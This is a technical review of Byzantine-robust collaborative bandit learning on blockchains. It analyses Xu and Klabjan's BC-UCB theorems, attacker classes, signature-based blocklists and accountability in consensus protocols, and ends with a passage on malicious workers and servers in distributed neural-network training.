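This steep dependence probably comes from the proof rather than from tolerating more attackers. The proof bounds the sixth power of the error, because that is the penalty used, and then takes a sixth root to bound the error itself. The error of an ordinary average falls much faster, as 1/√n. However, the participants use the wide bonus when they choose arms, so they would actually explore for that long.

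DeMABAR also tolerates any malicious share below one half, and Hu and colleagues prove a regret bound for it that grows only as 1/Δ. For two arms with a gap of 0.1, 10,000 rounds and ten fully connected participants with α = 0.4, that bound is about 500 per honest participant, ignoring constants. The corresponding figure for Theorem 2 is about 920,000, although a participant who chose the wrong arm in every round would lose only 1,000. DeMABAR's participants have an easier task, since they don't have to agree on anything before they receive their rewards.

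### Worse than the bound for playing alone

Even Theorem 1 does not show that participants gain by joining. The regret bound for playing alone has a leading term of 8 ln T/Δ for each bad arm. Dividing Theorem 1's total by H gives 4C₁ ln T/Δ per honest participant, where C₁ must be at least 6Hkσ². Since σ² is at least 1/H and k is at least 1, C₁ is at least 6. The leading term is therefore at least 24 ln T/Δ, three times the one for playing alone.

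It gets worse as the group grows. The table uses 0/1 rewards, with the usual σ² of 1/4, k = 1, a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 rounds. With these values, the leading term for playing alone is 368, and always pulling the worse arm gives a regret of 2,000.

| Honest participants | Smallest C₁ | Leading term per participant | Compared with playing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1,105 | 3 times |
| 20 | 30 | 5,526 | 15 times |
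| 100 | 150 | 27,631 | 75 times |

With 20 or more honest participants, the bound is higher than the largest loss that wrong pulls could cause. Setting C₁ = 30 also makes participants explore more in practice, because their bonus is almost four times that of an ordinary UCB player, who uses C₁ = 2. The proof needs C₁ to be twice the stated value, because the stated value only limits the chance of a misleading estimate in round t to 1/t, not the claimed 1/t². Keeping the stated value would add another term of order ln T to the bound.

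The factor H comes from a loose step in the proof, not from the attacks. Honest participants all pull the same arms, so after n pulls each, the plain average of their Hn rewards has variance σ²/(Hn). The proof uses a variance of Hkσ²/n, which is about H² times as large. A more direct argument would use the fact that a trimmed average is never further from the truth than the worst honest report. Participants would then need a bonus that grows only slightly with ln H to guard against a large error in any of the H reports. That would bring the bound close to the one for playing alone, but it still wouldn't show a gain from collaborating.

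Xu and Klabjan (2026), in *Open Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit with Applications in Permissionless Blockchain*, obtain bounds that grow far more slowly with the size of the group. They study groups whose members arrive and leave at random, and extend the problem to a blockchain that anyone can join, where some members are malicious. Their upper bound on the group's total regret is of the order of the largest of M₀ (the initial number of participants), ln T and, in some cases, ln²T/M₀. For 20 initial participants and 10,000 rounds, this is of order 20 for the whole group, or about one each. Like the O(ln T) of Theorem 2, these orders omit constants that may depend on the gap.

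### What BC-UCB takes as known

The guarantees in the 2024 paper also depend on information that a real group would struggle to get:

- The validators must know f, the number of malicious participants, in order to trim. An upper limit would also work, but a high one throws away honest reports.
- The environment must know who is malicious, since it charges the honest participants and pays the malicious ones.
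- For the charge in Theorem 2, the environment must also know every arm's true mean reward, which is exactly what the group is trying to learn.
- In the pseudocode, an honest participant stops rotating through the arms only when every honest participant passes its filter on pull counts. It cannot apply this test without knowing who is honest.

In the smart-home example, the manufacturer would have to know which suppliers were dishonest and, under Theorem 2, how well each device really engages consumers. With that knowledge, it could simply exclude the dishonest suppliers and announce the best device.

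The charge can also help identify attackers. If rewards are always 0 or 1 and c is 0.1, an honest participant who receives 0.9 or −0.1 knows that the list included somebody malicious. If there is no charge, nobody on that round's list was malicious. By comparing lists over many rounds, validators could narrow down who is malicious, even if the attackers' reports look ordinary. BC-UCB does not use this evidence.

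Xu and Klabjan report no experiments with BC-UCB, so the paper doesn't show how much regret participants would have in practice, with or without an attack. Its bounds are too loose to show whether pooling helps.

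## Three quarters malicious or more: counting the two kinds of attacker separately

From Theorem 3 onwards, Xu and Klabjan count attackers separately according to what they do. The share of attackers the group can tolerate then rises from half to nearly three quarters, and in one case to almost all participants. These results apply only when the attackers limit their behavior in specific ways.

### The classes of attacker

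Each participant in the blockchain bandit reports estimates and helps the validators agree. It can do each job honestly or dishonestly, which gives four kinds of behaviour.

| Participant | Estimates | Agreement step |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Reports truthfully | Follows the protocol |
| Estimator-only attacker | Reports falsely | Follows the protocol |
| Consensus-only attacker | Reports truthfully | Breaks the protocol |
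| Attacker of both | Reports falsely | Breaks the protocol |

Xu and Klabjan define one set for the estimator-only attackers and another for everyone who attacks the consensus, including those who also lie about their estimates. Below, A₁ is the size of the first set and A₂ is the size of the second. With H honest participants, the group has M = H + A₁ + A₂ members. Any attacker may also try to forge signatures.

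Some attackers have a reason to misbehave in only one job. A supplier who exaggerates how well a device sells still wants the validators to agree, because it receives nothing when they fail. A participant with a broken sensor and working software also counts as an estimator-only attacker. Someone who only wants to stop the payments may not bother to falsify estimates.

A participant who sends different reports to different validators doesn't fit neatly into any of these classes, and the proofs of the later theorems don't cover this attack.

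### Theorem 3: nearly three quarters malicious

Theorem 3 keeps the shrinking charge from Theorem 2. Every participant is a validator and takes a turn as commander in each round. Honest validators keep a blocklist of participants they have caught signing two different lists as commander, and they ignore those participants' reports. At least a quarter of the group must be honest, and two further conditions must hold:

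- A₁ < H − 1
- A₂ < M/2 − 1

If the group approves every block, the regret bound is the same as in Theorem 2, except that 3L replaces the burn-in term (c + 1)L. The proof reuses the earlier analysis, so regret still grows as 1/Δ⁵.

Together, the two conditions require slightly more than a quarter of the group to be honest. Adding up the members gives

M = H + A₁ + A₂ < H + (H − 1) + (M/2 − 1),

which simplifies to H > M/4 + 1. A group of 100 therefore needs at least 27 honest participants. If it has exactly 27, it can also contain 25 estimator-only attackers and 48 consensus attackers. Small groups need a larger honest share: seven out of 20, or four out of eight.

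The first condition protects the estimates. Once the blocklist has removed the 48 consensus attackers' reports, 27 honest reports and 25 false ones remain. The second protects the vote. The 27 honest participants and the 25 estimator-only attackers all follow the protocol, so 52 of the 100 validators support the correct list.

To win this vote, the honest participants need 24 more votes, which must come from participants who are lying about their estimates. As validators, these liars have to work out the trusted list correctly and support it, even where it leaves out their own reports. If two of the 25 refuse, the correct list gets only 50 votes and the group rejects the block.

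### The blocklist has to come before trimming

Xu and Klabjan describe validators trimming the reports before applying the blocklist, and set f to the total number of malicious participants. Here that number is 73, and trimming 73 reports from each end of 100 leaves none.

Suppose the validators instead use f = 25, the number of estimator-only attackers. For the arm worth 0.4, the 27 honest participants report about 0.4, the 25 estimator-only attackers report 0.9 and the 48 consensus attackers report 1. Trimming drops 25 honest reports and 25 reports of 1. The blocklist then removes the other 23 reports of 1. The remaining two honest reports and 25 reports of 0.9 average 0.86.

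Applying the blocklist first fixes the problem. It leaves 52 reports, and trimming 25 from each end leaves two honest ones. The proof is written as if the validators worked in this order.

The filter on pull counts needs a correction too. In the version for Theorem 3, a participant stays only if its count, multiplied by k, is at least as large as every other participant's. One attacker who claims a million pulls would disqualify every honest participant. Validators can avoid this by comparing each count with their own count, as they do in Theorem 1.

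### How the attackers have to divide themselves

With 73 malicious participants out of 100, the conditions hold only if exactly 25 of them are estimator-only attackers and the other 48 attack the consensus. The group would agree on false estimates if all 73 lied about their estimates but voted properly, and no list would win a majority if all 73 attacked the consensus. The table shows how the range of allowed splits widens as the honest share grows, with every malicious participant who is not an estimator-only attacker counted as a consensus attacker.

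| Honest | Malicious | Estimator-only attackers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 73 | Exactly 25 |
| 40 | 60 | 12 to 38 |
| 50 | 50 | 2 to 48 |
| 51 | 49 | 1 to 49 |
| 52 | 48 | Any number |

Attackers who collude can choose how to divide themselves between the two kinds. Under Theorem 3, a group can tolerate 48 attackers regardless of how they divide, one fewer than under Theorem 2. The higher totals help only a group that has independent reason to expect a particular mix, such as many broken sensors and few saboteurs. In their conclusion, Xu and Klabjan acknowledge that they rely on assumptions about the structure of malicious behaviour and suggest removing these assumptions in future work.

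### Theorem 4: a majority in each job

Theorem 4 allows "any" number of honest participants. It requires A₁ and A₂ each to be less than M/2 − 1, and it assumes that the consensus attackers report their estimates truthfully. The charge and the regret bound are the same as in Theorem 3. There is no blocklist, so the consensus attackers' reports count.

The two limits imply that H is greater than 2, so the group needs at least three honest participants if M is odd and four if M is even. This minimum doesn't grow with the group. In a group of 100, the minimum is four honest participants, with 48 attackers of each kind.

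| Participants | Number | Report truthfully | Follow the agreement protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Estimator-only attackers | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Consensus-only attackers | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 52 | 52 |

Although 96 of the 100 participants are malicious, 52 report truthfully and 52 follow the protocol. In general, the conditions require more than M/2 + 1 participants to do each. The two groups must therefore share more than two members, who are the honest participants.

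BC-UCB needs most of the reports to be truthful for trimming to work, and it needs more than half of the validators to support the correct list. The second requirement applies even though the signed-message protocol tolerates any number of traitors.

The limit of one half therefore still applies, but to each job separately. Under DeMABAR, the method of Hu and colleagues, there is no agreement to disrupt, so the 48 consensus-only attackers would behave like honest members. If everyone were connected, the malicious share would be about 0.48, within that method's limit of one half.

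### If the consensus attackers also lie

Suppose the 48 consensus attackers also report false estimates. For the arm worth 0.4, the four honest participants report about 0.4 and the other 96 report 0.9. With f = 48, trimming drops all four honest reports and leaves only reports of 0.9 in the trusted list.

The two numerical conditions of Theorem 4 still hold. The 48 participants who now make both kinds of attack still count as consensus attackers, so A₁ and A₂ are both 48 as before. But the assumption that consensus attackers report truthfully fails. Even if only two of the 48 lie, the truthful majority of 52 falls to 50.

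Theorem 3 does cover consensus attackers who lie, but it sets a much stricter limit on estimator-only attackers. After the blocklist removes the 48 consensus attackers, four honest participants and 48 estimator-only attackers remain, but the condition A₁ < H − 1 allows only two estimator-only attackers. To satisfy Theorem 3, the group would have to replace 23 of the estimator-only attackers with honest participants, which brings it back to 27 honest participants, 25 estimator-only attackers and 48 consensus attackers.

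The group also has to know in advance which theorem applies to its attackers. It needs a blocklist if the consensus attackers lie about their estimates, but if they report truthfully, as in Theorem 4, a blocklist removes 48 of the 52 truthful reports and leaves the estimator-only attackers with a large majority of those that remain.

The rules for Theorem 4 do not discourage a consensus attacker from lying in its reports, since validators use them whatever it does in the vote. The theorem's conditions are plausible for machines with working sensors and faulty network software, but an attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible has no reason to stay within them.

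### Theorem 6: a fixed charge and a minimum lie

Theorem 6 again uses the fixed charge c from Theorem 1, under which attackers who report accurately can make regret grow linearly with T. To prevent this, Xu and Klabjan assume that, for every arm, each estimator-only attacker's reports differ from honest ones by at least a known amount ε.

Validators use this separation in a further filter:

1. They compute the average of the trusted list, as before.
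2. They keep every participant whose report lies within ε/2 of that average.
3. They average the reports they kept and use the result to update the global estimate.

After a long enough burn-in, the trimmed average and the honest reports are all within ε/4 of the true mean. Honest reports are therefore within ε/2 of the trimmed average, so they pass. An attacker whose report is at least ε away from the honest reports fails, apart from borderline cases.

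Suppose ε = 0.2, four honest participants report 0.38, 0.39, 0.41 and 0.42, and a fifth participant reports 0.9. The trimmed average is 0.407, so the validators keep reports between 0.307 and 0.507, which includes the four honest reports but not the fifth. If the fifth participant reports 0.45 instead, trimming removes its report at first, but the new filter checks all the reports again and readmits it. The estimate is only 0.41, yet each honest participant incurs the charge. An attacker who lies about only one arm causes the same problem, because its reports for the other arms pass.

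A smaller ε would catch smaller lies, but honest participants would need far more data to pass. After about 370 pulls of the arm worth 0.4, the average is within 0.05 of the truth 95 times in 100. With ε = 0.02, the average would have to be within 0.005, which takes about 37,000 pulls, more than the 10,000 rounds in the earlier examples.

Xu and Klabjan state the formal assumption backwards. They define an "ε-safe zone" of participants who differ from honest ones by the required amount, and assume that it contains no estimator-only attackers, but the proof relies on the zone containing all of them.

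The proof also changes who triggers the charge, counting only reports from estimator-only attackers. Under the original rule, any report from a malicious participant triggers it. Regret would then be linear, because Theorem 6 inherits the conditions of Theorem 4, which allow up to 48 consensus attackers out of 100 to report truthfully and pass the filter in every round. Whoever gives out the rewards must therefore know who is malicious and which kind of attack each malicious participant makes.

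In return, the proof uses the square-root bonus of Theorem 1, so the regret bound grows as 1/Δ instead of 1/Δ⁵.

### Liars who draw from a fixed distribution

Xu and Klabjan describe their assumption as consistent with earlier work by Dubey and Pentland, but the two papers place opposite requirements on ε. *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making* (Dubey and Pentland, 2020) studies participants who send each other individual rewards instead of averages. With probability ε, a malicious participant replaces a reward with a random draw from another distribution. The other participants don't know this distribution, but it is fixed, so the attacker cannot adapt to what they report.

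Each participant uses half of the rewards it has received for an arm to find a range that contains most of them. It then averages those in the other half that fall within this range. The false rewards can still bias the result by up to about σ√ε, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and more data doesn't remove this bias. In the regret bound, each bad arm's gap Δ therefore shrinks to Δ − 2σ√ε. For 0/1 rewards with σ = 1/2 and a gap of 0.2, this is positive only if fewer than one message in 25 is false. (Their theorem asks only for ε < Δ/(2σ), or one in five here, which isn't enough to keep the reduced gap positive.)

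The algorithm treats every participant as malicious, including the one running it. If only half of them lie, the effect is the same as if all of them lied half as often. A group made up entirely of malicious participants can therefore still learn if each lies rarely enough. In a simulation with 200 participants, five arms and ε = 0.001, Dubey and Pentland found that regret was much lower than when everyone played alone. As in Theorem 4, the number of attackers can be very high because the theorem limits what each attacker does.

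Dubey and Pentland need ε to be small so that lies do little harm, whereas Xu and Klabjan need it to be large enough for validators to recognise the liars. A participant who falsifies one reward in a thousand is nearly harmless in the first system. In the second, that participant's average would be almost the same as an honest participant's, so it would pass the filter and trigger the fixed charge in every round.

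Xu and Klabjan's first version of the assumption copies the mixture of honest and false rewards, but this doesn't guarantee enough separation. Suppose ε = 0.2 and the false rewards for the arm worth 0.4 have a mean of 0.8. The attacker's average then tends to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48. This is only 0.08 above the true value, so the attacker passes a filter that allows a difference of 0.1. Their alternative version, which requires a minimum difference between the reports themselves, does work.

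### Theorem 7: choosing validators by reputation

Theorems 3 and 4 require a lot of communication because all M participants take turns as commander. If each participant in a group of 100 made one pull, the group would need 100 runs of 101 message rounds, or 10,100 rounds if the runs happened one after another. Theorem 7 reduces the number of validators by choosing those with the best reputations. It keeps the assumptions of Theorem 6, including the fixed charge and the minimum difference ε.

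A program on the blockchain scores each participant. It subtracts points for the squared distance between the participant's reports and the group's global estimates, and further points if the participant supplies a different estimate after the agreement step. The N highest-scoring participants become validators, where N is between H and 2H − 1.

If every honest participant outranks every attacker, the validators include all H honest participants and at most H − 1 attackers. Four honest participants would mean four to seven validators. Seven validators could finish in seven runs of eight message rounds each, or 56 rounds in all, if the protocol needs to allow only for traitors among the validators. To set N, the group has to know how many of its members are honest.

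The ranking depends on the minimum difference ε. Estimator-only attackers rank below honest participants because their reports are further from the global estimate. Without a minimum difference, this order can easily reverse. For example, if the global estimate is 0.403, an attacker who reports 0.40 scores better than an honest participant who reports 0.38.

Consensus attackers report truthfully, so only the penalty for inconsistency can reliably score them below honest participants. Both groups' reports are within ε/2 of the global estimate, so their accuracy scores can differ by chance by up to ε²/4 for each arm. The proof assumes that the penalty for any inconsistency is more than ε², which would outweigh this difference. But in the paper's formulas, the penalty grows with the size of the inconsistency. If the group agrees on 0.40 and an attacker supplies 0.50, the extra penalty is at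 most about ε²/100. A fixed deduction for any inconsistency would be safer.

The score also uses only the current round's reports and conduct. A consensus attacker who isn't a validator in a given round cannot misbehave in the agreement step, so it gets no penalty and looks like an honest participant when the program next chooses validators. The proof covers attackers who are serving as validators and attackers who are never chosen, but not those who become validators again after sitting out a round.

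In the example with four honest participants and 48 truthful consensus attackers, accuracy alone can't separate the two groups. If all 52 were equally likely to rank in the top seven, honest participants would be a majority of the validators only when all four were selected, about once in 7,700 rounds. To keep the attackers out, the program would have to carry penalties over from one round to the next.

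## Tracing consensus attackers by their signatures

Theorem 3 allows for 73 malicious participants out of 100 only because the validators catch the consensus attackers among them and ignore their reports. Two conflicting messages signed by the same commander prove that commander's guilt. Xu and Klabjan use a signature scheme built from a tree of linked numbers, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) described in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*.

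### The signature tree

The scheme needs two functions, f₀ and f₁, that each rearrange the same set of numbers. Anyone can apply them, but only the owner of the secret key can reverse them. It must also be practically impossible to find a *claw*, which is a pair of numbers x and y with f₀(x) = f₁(y).

Goldwasser and colleagues construct such functions from a number n that is the product of two secret primes. To compute f₀(x), take the remainder of x² after division by n. For f₁(x), use 4x² instead. If the remainder is more than n/2, subtract it from n. With the primes 3 and 7, n is 21 and the functions act on only three numbers:

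| x | f₀(x) | f₁(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |

Claws are easy to find in a table this small. For example, f₀(1) and f₁(4) both equal 1. This claw also reveals the secret primes, because x + 2y = 9 shares the factor 3 with 21. Any claw for a larger n reveals a prime factor in the same way, so finding a claw is at least as hard as factoring n.

A signer starts from a number publicly known to be its own. To sign a string of bits, it applies the inverse of f₀ for each 0 and the inverse of f₁ for each 1. Suppose the known number is 5 and the string is 01. The inverse of f₀ turns 5 into 4, and the inverse of f₁ turns 4 into 1. The signer publishes this 1 as a *tag*. Anyone can check the tag by applying f₁ and then f₀, which turns 1 into 4 and then 4 back into 5.

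The signer can safely use each number to authenticate only one string, because two tags for the same number would reveal a claw. So the signer builds a tree. The root, which is part of the signer's public key, authenticates a pair of random numbers. Each of those authenticates another pair, and so on down to the leaves. The signer uses a new leaf for each message and ties the message to it with a second pair of functions. The signature consists of all the tags and numbers on the path from the root to the message. A validator checks every link and confirms that the path starts at the published root.

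A tree with b levels has enough leaves for 2^b signatures. Under Theorem 3, a participant in a group of 100 signs about 100 messages per round, one in each commander's run of the agreement protocol. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about a million signatures, which requires 20 levels. The signer can build the tree as it signs and needs to store only its secret key and its latest signature.

### What a forger would have to do

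Goldwasser and colleagues rule out even the weakest kind of forgery, *existential forgery*, in which the attacker produces a valid signature on at least one message that the owner never signed, which may be random nonsense. They rule it out even under an *adaptive chosen-message attack*, in which the attacker can first have the owner sign any messages it likes, choosing each one after studying the earlier signatures. Their example is a notary who signs documents on demand. Validators are in much the same position, since the signed-message protocol SM requires them to countersign whatever list the commander sends.

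Their main theorem assumes that claw-free functions exist and covers attackers whose computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the key length k. For every polynomial Q, such an attacker has less than a 1/Q(k) chance of producing an existential forgery once k is large enough. The proof turns a successful forger into a method for finding claws. A forged signature must leave the genuine tree at some point. If it branches off from a number that already authenticates something else, the two tags give a claw. If it continues from a number the signer has not used yet, the forger has inverted a function without the key, which would also make claws easy to find.

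Xu and Klabjan's bound on forgeries, 1/l^(T−1) for signatures of length l over T rounds, doesn't follow from this theorem. The theorem lets a group fix a polynomial, such as k³ or k¹⁰⁰, and then choose a key long enough for it. The exponent in their bound grows with T, so the necessary key length may grow too. More rounds also give attackers more time and more signatures to study, so the risk should rise with T.

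The regret bound still holds under a weaker claim. Suppose the key is long enough that the chance of any forgery during the whole run is at most 1/T. Even if a single forgery made an honest participant lose its rewards in all T rounds, the participant's expected loss from forgery would be at most 1. The theorem allows this assumption as long as T grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length.

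### From two signed lists to one blocked participant

Suppose the fifth of five participants is the commander. It signs a trusted list with participants 2, 3 and 4 for the first two validators, and a list with participants 1, 2 and 3 for the other two. The honest validators then proceed as follows:

1. They forward what they received, as SM requires, so all four end up with both lists and the commander's signature on each.
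2. Each validator follows the path in both signatures back to its root. The root is the same, so the same secret key produced both.
3. The validator looks up this root in the published list of public keys. It belongs to the fifth key, and the order of the list is fixed, so the signer is participant 5.
4. The validator adds participant 5 to its blocklist and removes that participant's estimates from the trusted list.

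Xu and Klabjan call the signature a "Chandelier tree" and justify the tracing with a lemma from the 1988 paper, but that lemma is about extracting a claw from a forgery. The mistake is harmless because the validators need only the ordinary procedure for verifying a signature.

Each validator can check the two signed lists itself, so it doesn't matter who passed them on, and the method still works when most of the group is malicious. An accusation without proof is convincing only if accusers outnumber attackers, since otherwise all the accusers might be lying. With 73 attackers among 100 participants, that would take 74 accusers, but only 27 participants are honest.

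The rule needs a few details that the paper leaves out:

- Only the signature that a participant gives as commander should count. Honest validators countersign every new list they receive, so in the example all four of them have also signed two different lists.
- Each list must carry the number of its round and run, to stop attackers from replaying an honest commander's old lists. The messages in BC-UCB contain only the list and the signature. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that passing on a genuine signature is not forgery, so their theorem gives no protection here.
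- Validators should share the evidence before they act on it. An accomplice could show the second list to one validator too late for SM to accept it. That validator would have valid proof, but if it blocked the commander on its own, its trusted list would no longer match the others'.

A blocked participant no longer influences the estimates but can still vote, which is why Theorem 3 requires that fewer than half of the participants attack the consensus. If validators also ignored the votes of blocked participants, attackers they had already caught would no longer count toward this limit. In the example with 27 honest participants, 25 estimator-only attackers and 48 consensus attackers, ignoring the votes of the consensus attackers would leave 52 voters, all supporting the correct list.

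### Theorem 5: choosing the commanders by lottery

The blocklist can catch only participants who have served as commander. Under Theorem 3, everyone serves in every round, which takes a great many messages. Theorem 5 uses a lottery instead. In each round, an honest participant becomes a commander with probability 1 − ln T/T, and a malicious one with probability

ln(A/η) / L,

where A is the number of malicious participants, L is the length of the burn-in period and η is a small permitted chance of failure.

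With 50 attackers, η = 0.01 and L = 100, each attacker serves with probability ln(5,000)/100, or about 0.085 per round. The chance that a particular attacker never serves in 100 rounds is about 0.00014, so the chance that any of the 50 is left out is at most 0.007. By the end of the burn-in, all of them have served with probability at least 0.99, as intended. (In the appendix, Xu and Klabjan divide by T instead of L. With 10,000 rounds, each attacker would then have only an 8 per cent chance of serving in the first 100.)

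The lottery uses different probabilities for honest and malicious participants, although Xu and Klabjan state that nobody knows in advance who is malicious. Anyone who could set these probabilities correctly could block the attackers straight away.

It also saves less than it could. With 10,000 rounds, honest participants serve in each round with probability 0.999, so a group of 50 honest and 50 malicious participants still has about 54 commanders per round, although one honest commander is enough. If all 100 participants served with probability 0.13, there would be about 13 commanders per round. Only about nine of the 10,000 rounds would have no honest commander, which is roughly the ln T failures that the proof allows. All 50 attackers would still serve at least once within 100 rounds with probability above 0.9999. To set this probability, the group would need to know roughly how many members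 were malicious, but not which ones.

An attacker who signs only one list as commander is not exposed, and it can still vote falsely when others are commander. Xu and Klabjan assume in the proof of Theorem 3 that every consensus attacker ends up on the blocklist, because each serves as commander. If the 48 consensus attackers in the example avoided signing conflicting lists, the blocklist would stay empty, and 73 false reports could outnumber the 27 honest ones.

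The blocklist also conflicts with Theorem 5's assumptions. The theorem takes its conditions from Theorem 4, and under those conditions a blocklist removes truthful reports that the group needs. The method's description includes a blocklist, but the proof uses the version without one.

### Misconduct that leaves no contradiction

A commander can send everybody the same signed false list, such as one that replaces an honest participant with an accomplice. The validators reject the list because it differs from the one they computed, so the attack wastes only one run. But the commander has not contradicted itself, so it stays off the blocklist and can do the same in the next round. An outsider with all the signed reports could redo the trimming, but not the filter on pull counts, because the participants keep those counts secret.

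Silence is harder to prove because it leaves no signature to examine. If the second validator complains that the commander sent it nothing, either of them could be lying. A large number of complaints would settle the matter, but a commander can avoid this by ignoring only a few validators. *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (2021) notes, in reviewing earlier systems, that some malicious participants may remain under suspicion forever without proof of guilt. *Vigil* (2026) considers this kind of selective silence. Under SM, a commander who ignores only some validators does little damage, because the others forward its list.

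Signatures do not expose participants who lie only about their own rewards. The blocks in BC-UCB contain signed averages and signed rewards, so anyone can check that the two agree. However, the participant signs both, and it can invent rewards to match a false average. Xu and Klabjan do not propose it, but the environment could sign each reward when it issues it. A participant could then be asked to support its average with rewards signed by the environment.

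In another case, validators receive evidence of dishonesty but do not use it. The fifth participant can stop a block by reporting 0.40 to two validators and 0.9 to the other two. It signs both reports, so together they prove that it was dishonest. The blocklist covers only commanders' messages. If validators also exchanged signed reports and applied the same rule to them, the participant could stop a block this way only once.

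### How many culprits a protocol can prove

Consensus researchers call this kind of tracing *accountability*. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) defines a protocol as accountable if, whenever participants have reached conflicting results, an audit can find at least one culprit with irrefutable proof. Several protocols guarantee that an audit can find many more than one culprit.

*Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (2017) describes a protocol for blockchains whose validators each put down a deposit. A final decision needs votes from validators holding two thirds of the deposits. If 100 validators have equal deposits, each decision needs 67 votes. Two conflicting decisions would need 134 votes, so at least 34 validators must have voted for both. A validator loses its deposit if it breaks either of two rules, called *slashing conditions*. It may not sign two different votes for the same height in the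 chain, and it may not sign a vote whose span of the chain encloses that of another of its votes. Conflicting final decisions are possible only if validators with at least a third of the deposits break one of these rules.

Two signed votes are enough to prove an offence, whatever the state of the chain. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020) explains that any other validator can submit the proof and may receive a reward for it. *Snap-and-Chat Protocols* (2020) gives similar conditions for another protocol, HotStuff, and proves that an honest validator never violates them. Without this guarantee, a group could punish members who had followed the protocol.

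Polygraph, which does not rely on deposits, reaches agreement if fewer than a third of the participants are malicious, according to *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023). If two honest participants ever decide differently, every honest participant eventually identifies at least a third of the group as culprits.

The number of culprits depends on how many votes a decision needs. If a decision takes h votes out of n, two conflicting decisions share at least 2h − n voters, which is the number that *Basilic* (2022) guarantees to identify. Requiring more votes exposes more culprits, but it also makes it easier to block decisions by staying silent. For a group of 100:

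| Votes needed | Culprits identified after a disagreement | Silent participants who can block a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | At least 2 | 50 |
| 67 | At least 34 | 34 |
| 80 | At least 60 | 21 |
| 90 | At least 80 | 11 |

Signatures may not expose every attacker. If 48 of 100 participants are malicious and a decision requires 67 votes, 34 attackers can sign conflicting votes while the other 14 do nothing provably wrong.

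*BFT Protocol Forensics* (2020) measures an audit by how many malicious participants it can handle, how many honest participants must hand over their records, and how many culprits it can prove guilty. Its main finding is that these numbers depend on minor protocol details that don't affect security or speed. According to *Chasing the Speed of Light* (2023), such audits can prove the guilt of at least t + 1 culprits, where t is the number of attackers the protocol normally tolerates, even if up to two thirds of the group is malicious. With 100 participants and t = 33, that means at least 34 culprits among as many as 66 attackers.

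Casper and Polygraph guarantee these numbers only after the group has made conflicting decisions. Validators in BC-UCB can block a commander as soon as they see two conflicting lists, even if the attack had no effect. Casper's validators can also prove that a single member broke a slashing condition, without waiting for conflicting decisions. Basilic detects and removes participants who try to cause a disagreement and fail, as *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* explains. However, BC-UCB depends on a known limit on message delays. Casper is designed for networks without such a limit, according to *SoK* (2025), and tolerates at most a third of its validators being faulty.

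Basilic also counts attackers by type. It reaches agreement if

n > 3t + d + 2q,

where t participants may do anything, d are *deceitful*, meaning that they try to make others disagree, and q have benign faults such as crashes. A group of 100 can tolerate 33 attackers of the general kind and no others. It can also tolerate 10 general attackers, 40 deceitful ones and 14 with benign faults, since 30 + 40 + 28 = 98. The total is then 64. Deceitful participants count least because they leave evidence, so the others can identify and remove them. Xu and Klabjan's higher totals also depend on the mix of attackers, but they separate false estimates from attacks on the agreement, while Basilic separates different ways of disrupting the agreement itself.

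### When anyone can join

If anyone can register a new key, a blocked participant can return under a new one. One attacker can also register many keys, so a condition such as "fewer than half of the participants" limits the attacker's keys rather than the number of people behind them. Casper avoids this by weighting votes by deposit size. An attacker that splits its deposit among ten keys gains no extra votes, and it has to make a new deposit to return after losing the old one. Even so, *Bitcoin Staking* (2024) warns that identifying malicious validators does not ensure that they lose their deposits. For example, a validator may have withdrawn its money before anyone presents the proof.

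Newcomers have not seen earlier misconduct, but they can check a stored pair of conflicting messages themselves. They could not check the private blocklists of Vial and colleagues, which rest on one participant's experience. The group would have to keep a dated record of its keys so that newcomers could tell who held which key when the messages were sent.

In BC-UCB, the set of participants is fixed. In their 2026 paper on open groups, Xu and Klabjan let participants arrive and leave at random, and add rules for how existing members combine information and how new members gain access to it. In the blockchain version, participants that comply with the mechanism are honest, and those that don't are malicious and may disrupt the honest ones.

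The size of such a group can grow with the number of rounds, and so can its total regret. Xu and Klabjan give (M₀ + T) ln T as the naive bound, where M₀ is the initial number of participants and T is the number of rounds. With 20 initial participants and 10,000 rounds, this is about 92,000, ignoring constants, while their upper bound is of order 20. They also prove that every *consistent* algorithm, roughly one that performs well on every bandit problem, has regret of at least order ln T and at least order M₀. These lower bounds are 9 and 20 in the example, so the upper bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

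There can be a gap between the upper and lower bounds for very small groups. With two initial participants, the ln²T/M₀ term in the upper bound is 42 when it applies, while the general lower bounds reach only 9. Xu and Klabjan prove stronger lower bounds, of order ln T + M₀ or ln²T, for a narrower class of algorithms that includes their own. None of these orders includes the number of malicious participants, so they do not show how much regret each additional attacker causes.

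## Malicious workers and malicious servers in gradient-based training

When many machines train a neural network together, they usually have one of two roles. *Workers* hold the data, and a *server* holds the model, a list of numbers called parameters. In each step, every worker downloads the model, computes a gradient on a small random batch of its data and sends the gradient to the server. The server averages the gradients and adjusts the model in the direction that reduces the loss. The *learning rate* sets the size of the adjustment.

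A robust average protects the model against some malicious workers, but a malicious server can ignore every gradient and write any model. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, therefore run several copies of the server and trust no single machine. Their algorithm, LiuBei, needs at least 2f + 1 workers to tolerate f malicious workers, and 3g + 1 servers to tolerate g malicious servers. Their illustration has seven workers, three of them malicious, and four servers, one of them malicious. The four attackers communicate over a secret network, know all the training data and can read the honest workers' gradients.

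### Two roles with separate limits

A worker who sends a false gradient carries out an estimator attack. A server that sends a false model attacks the shared result, much as a dishonest commander does. But it cannot stop training by splitting a majority, because the servers never vote and honest servers may hold slightly different models. It can only pass on a bad model, which is a kind of false estimate. The workers use statistical checks to look for such models.

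A malicious worker can also attack the shared result by sending different gradients to different servers, which pushes the servers' models apart. In BC-UCB, a participant who sends different reports to different validators can stop the block, whereas in LiuBei training continues and the servers correct the differences later.

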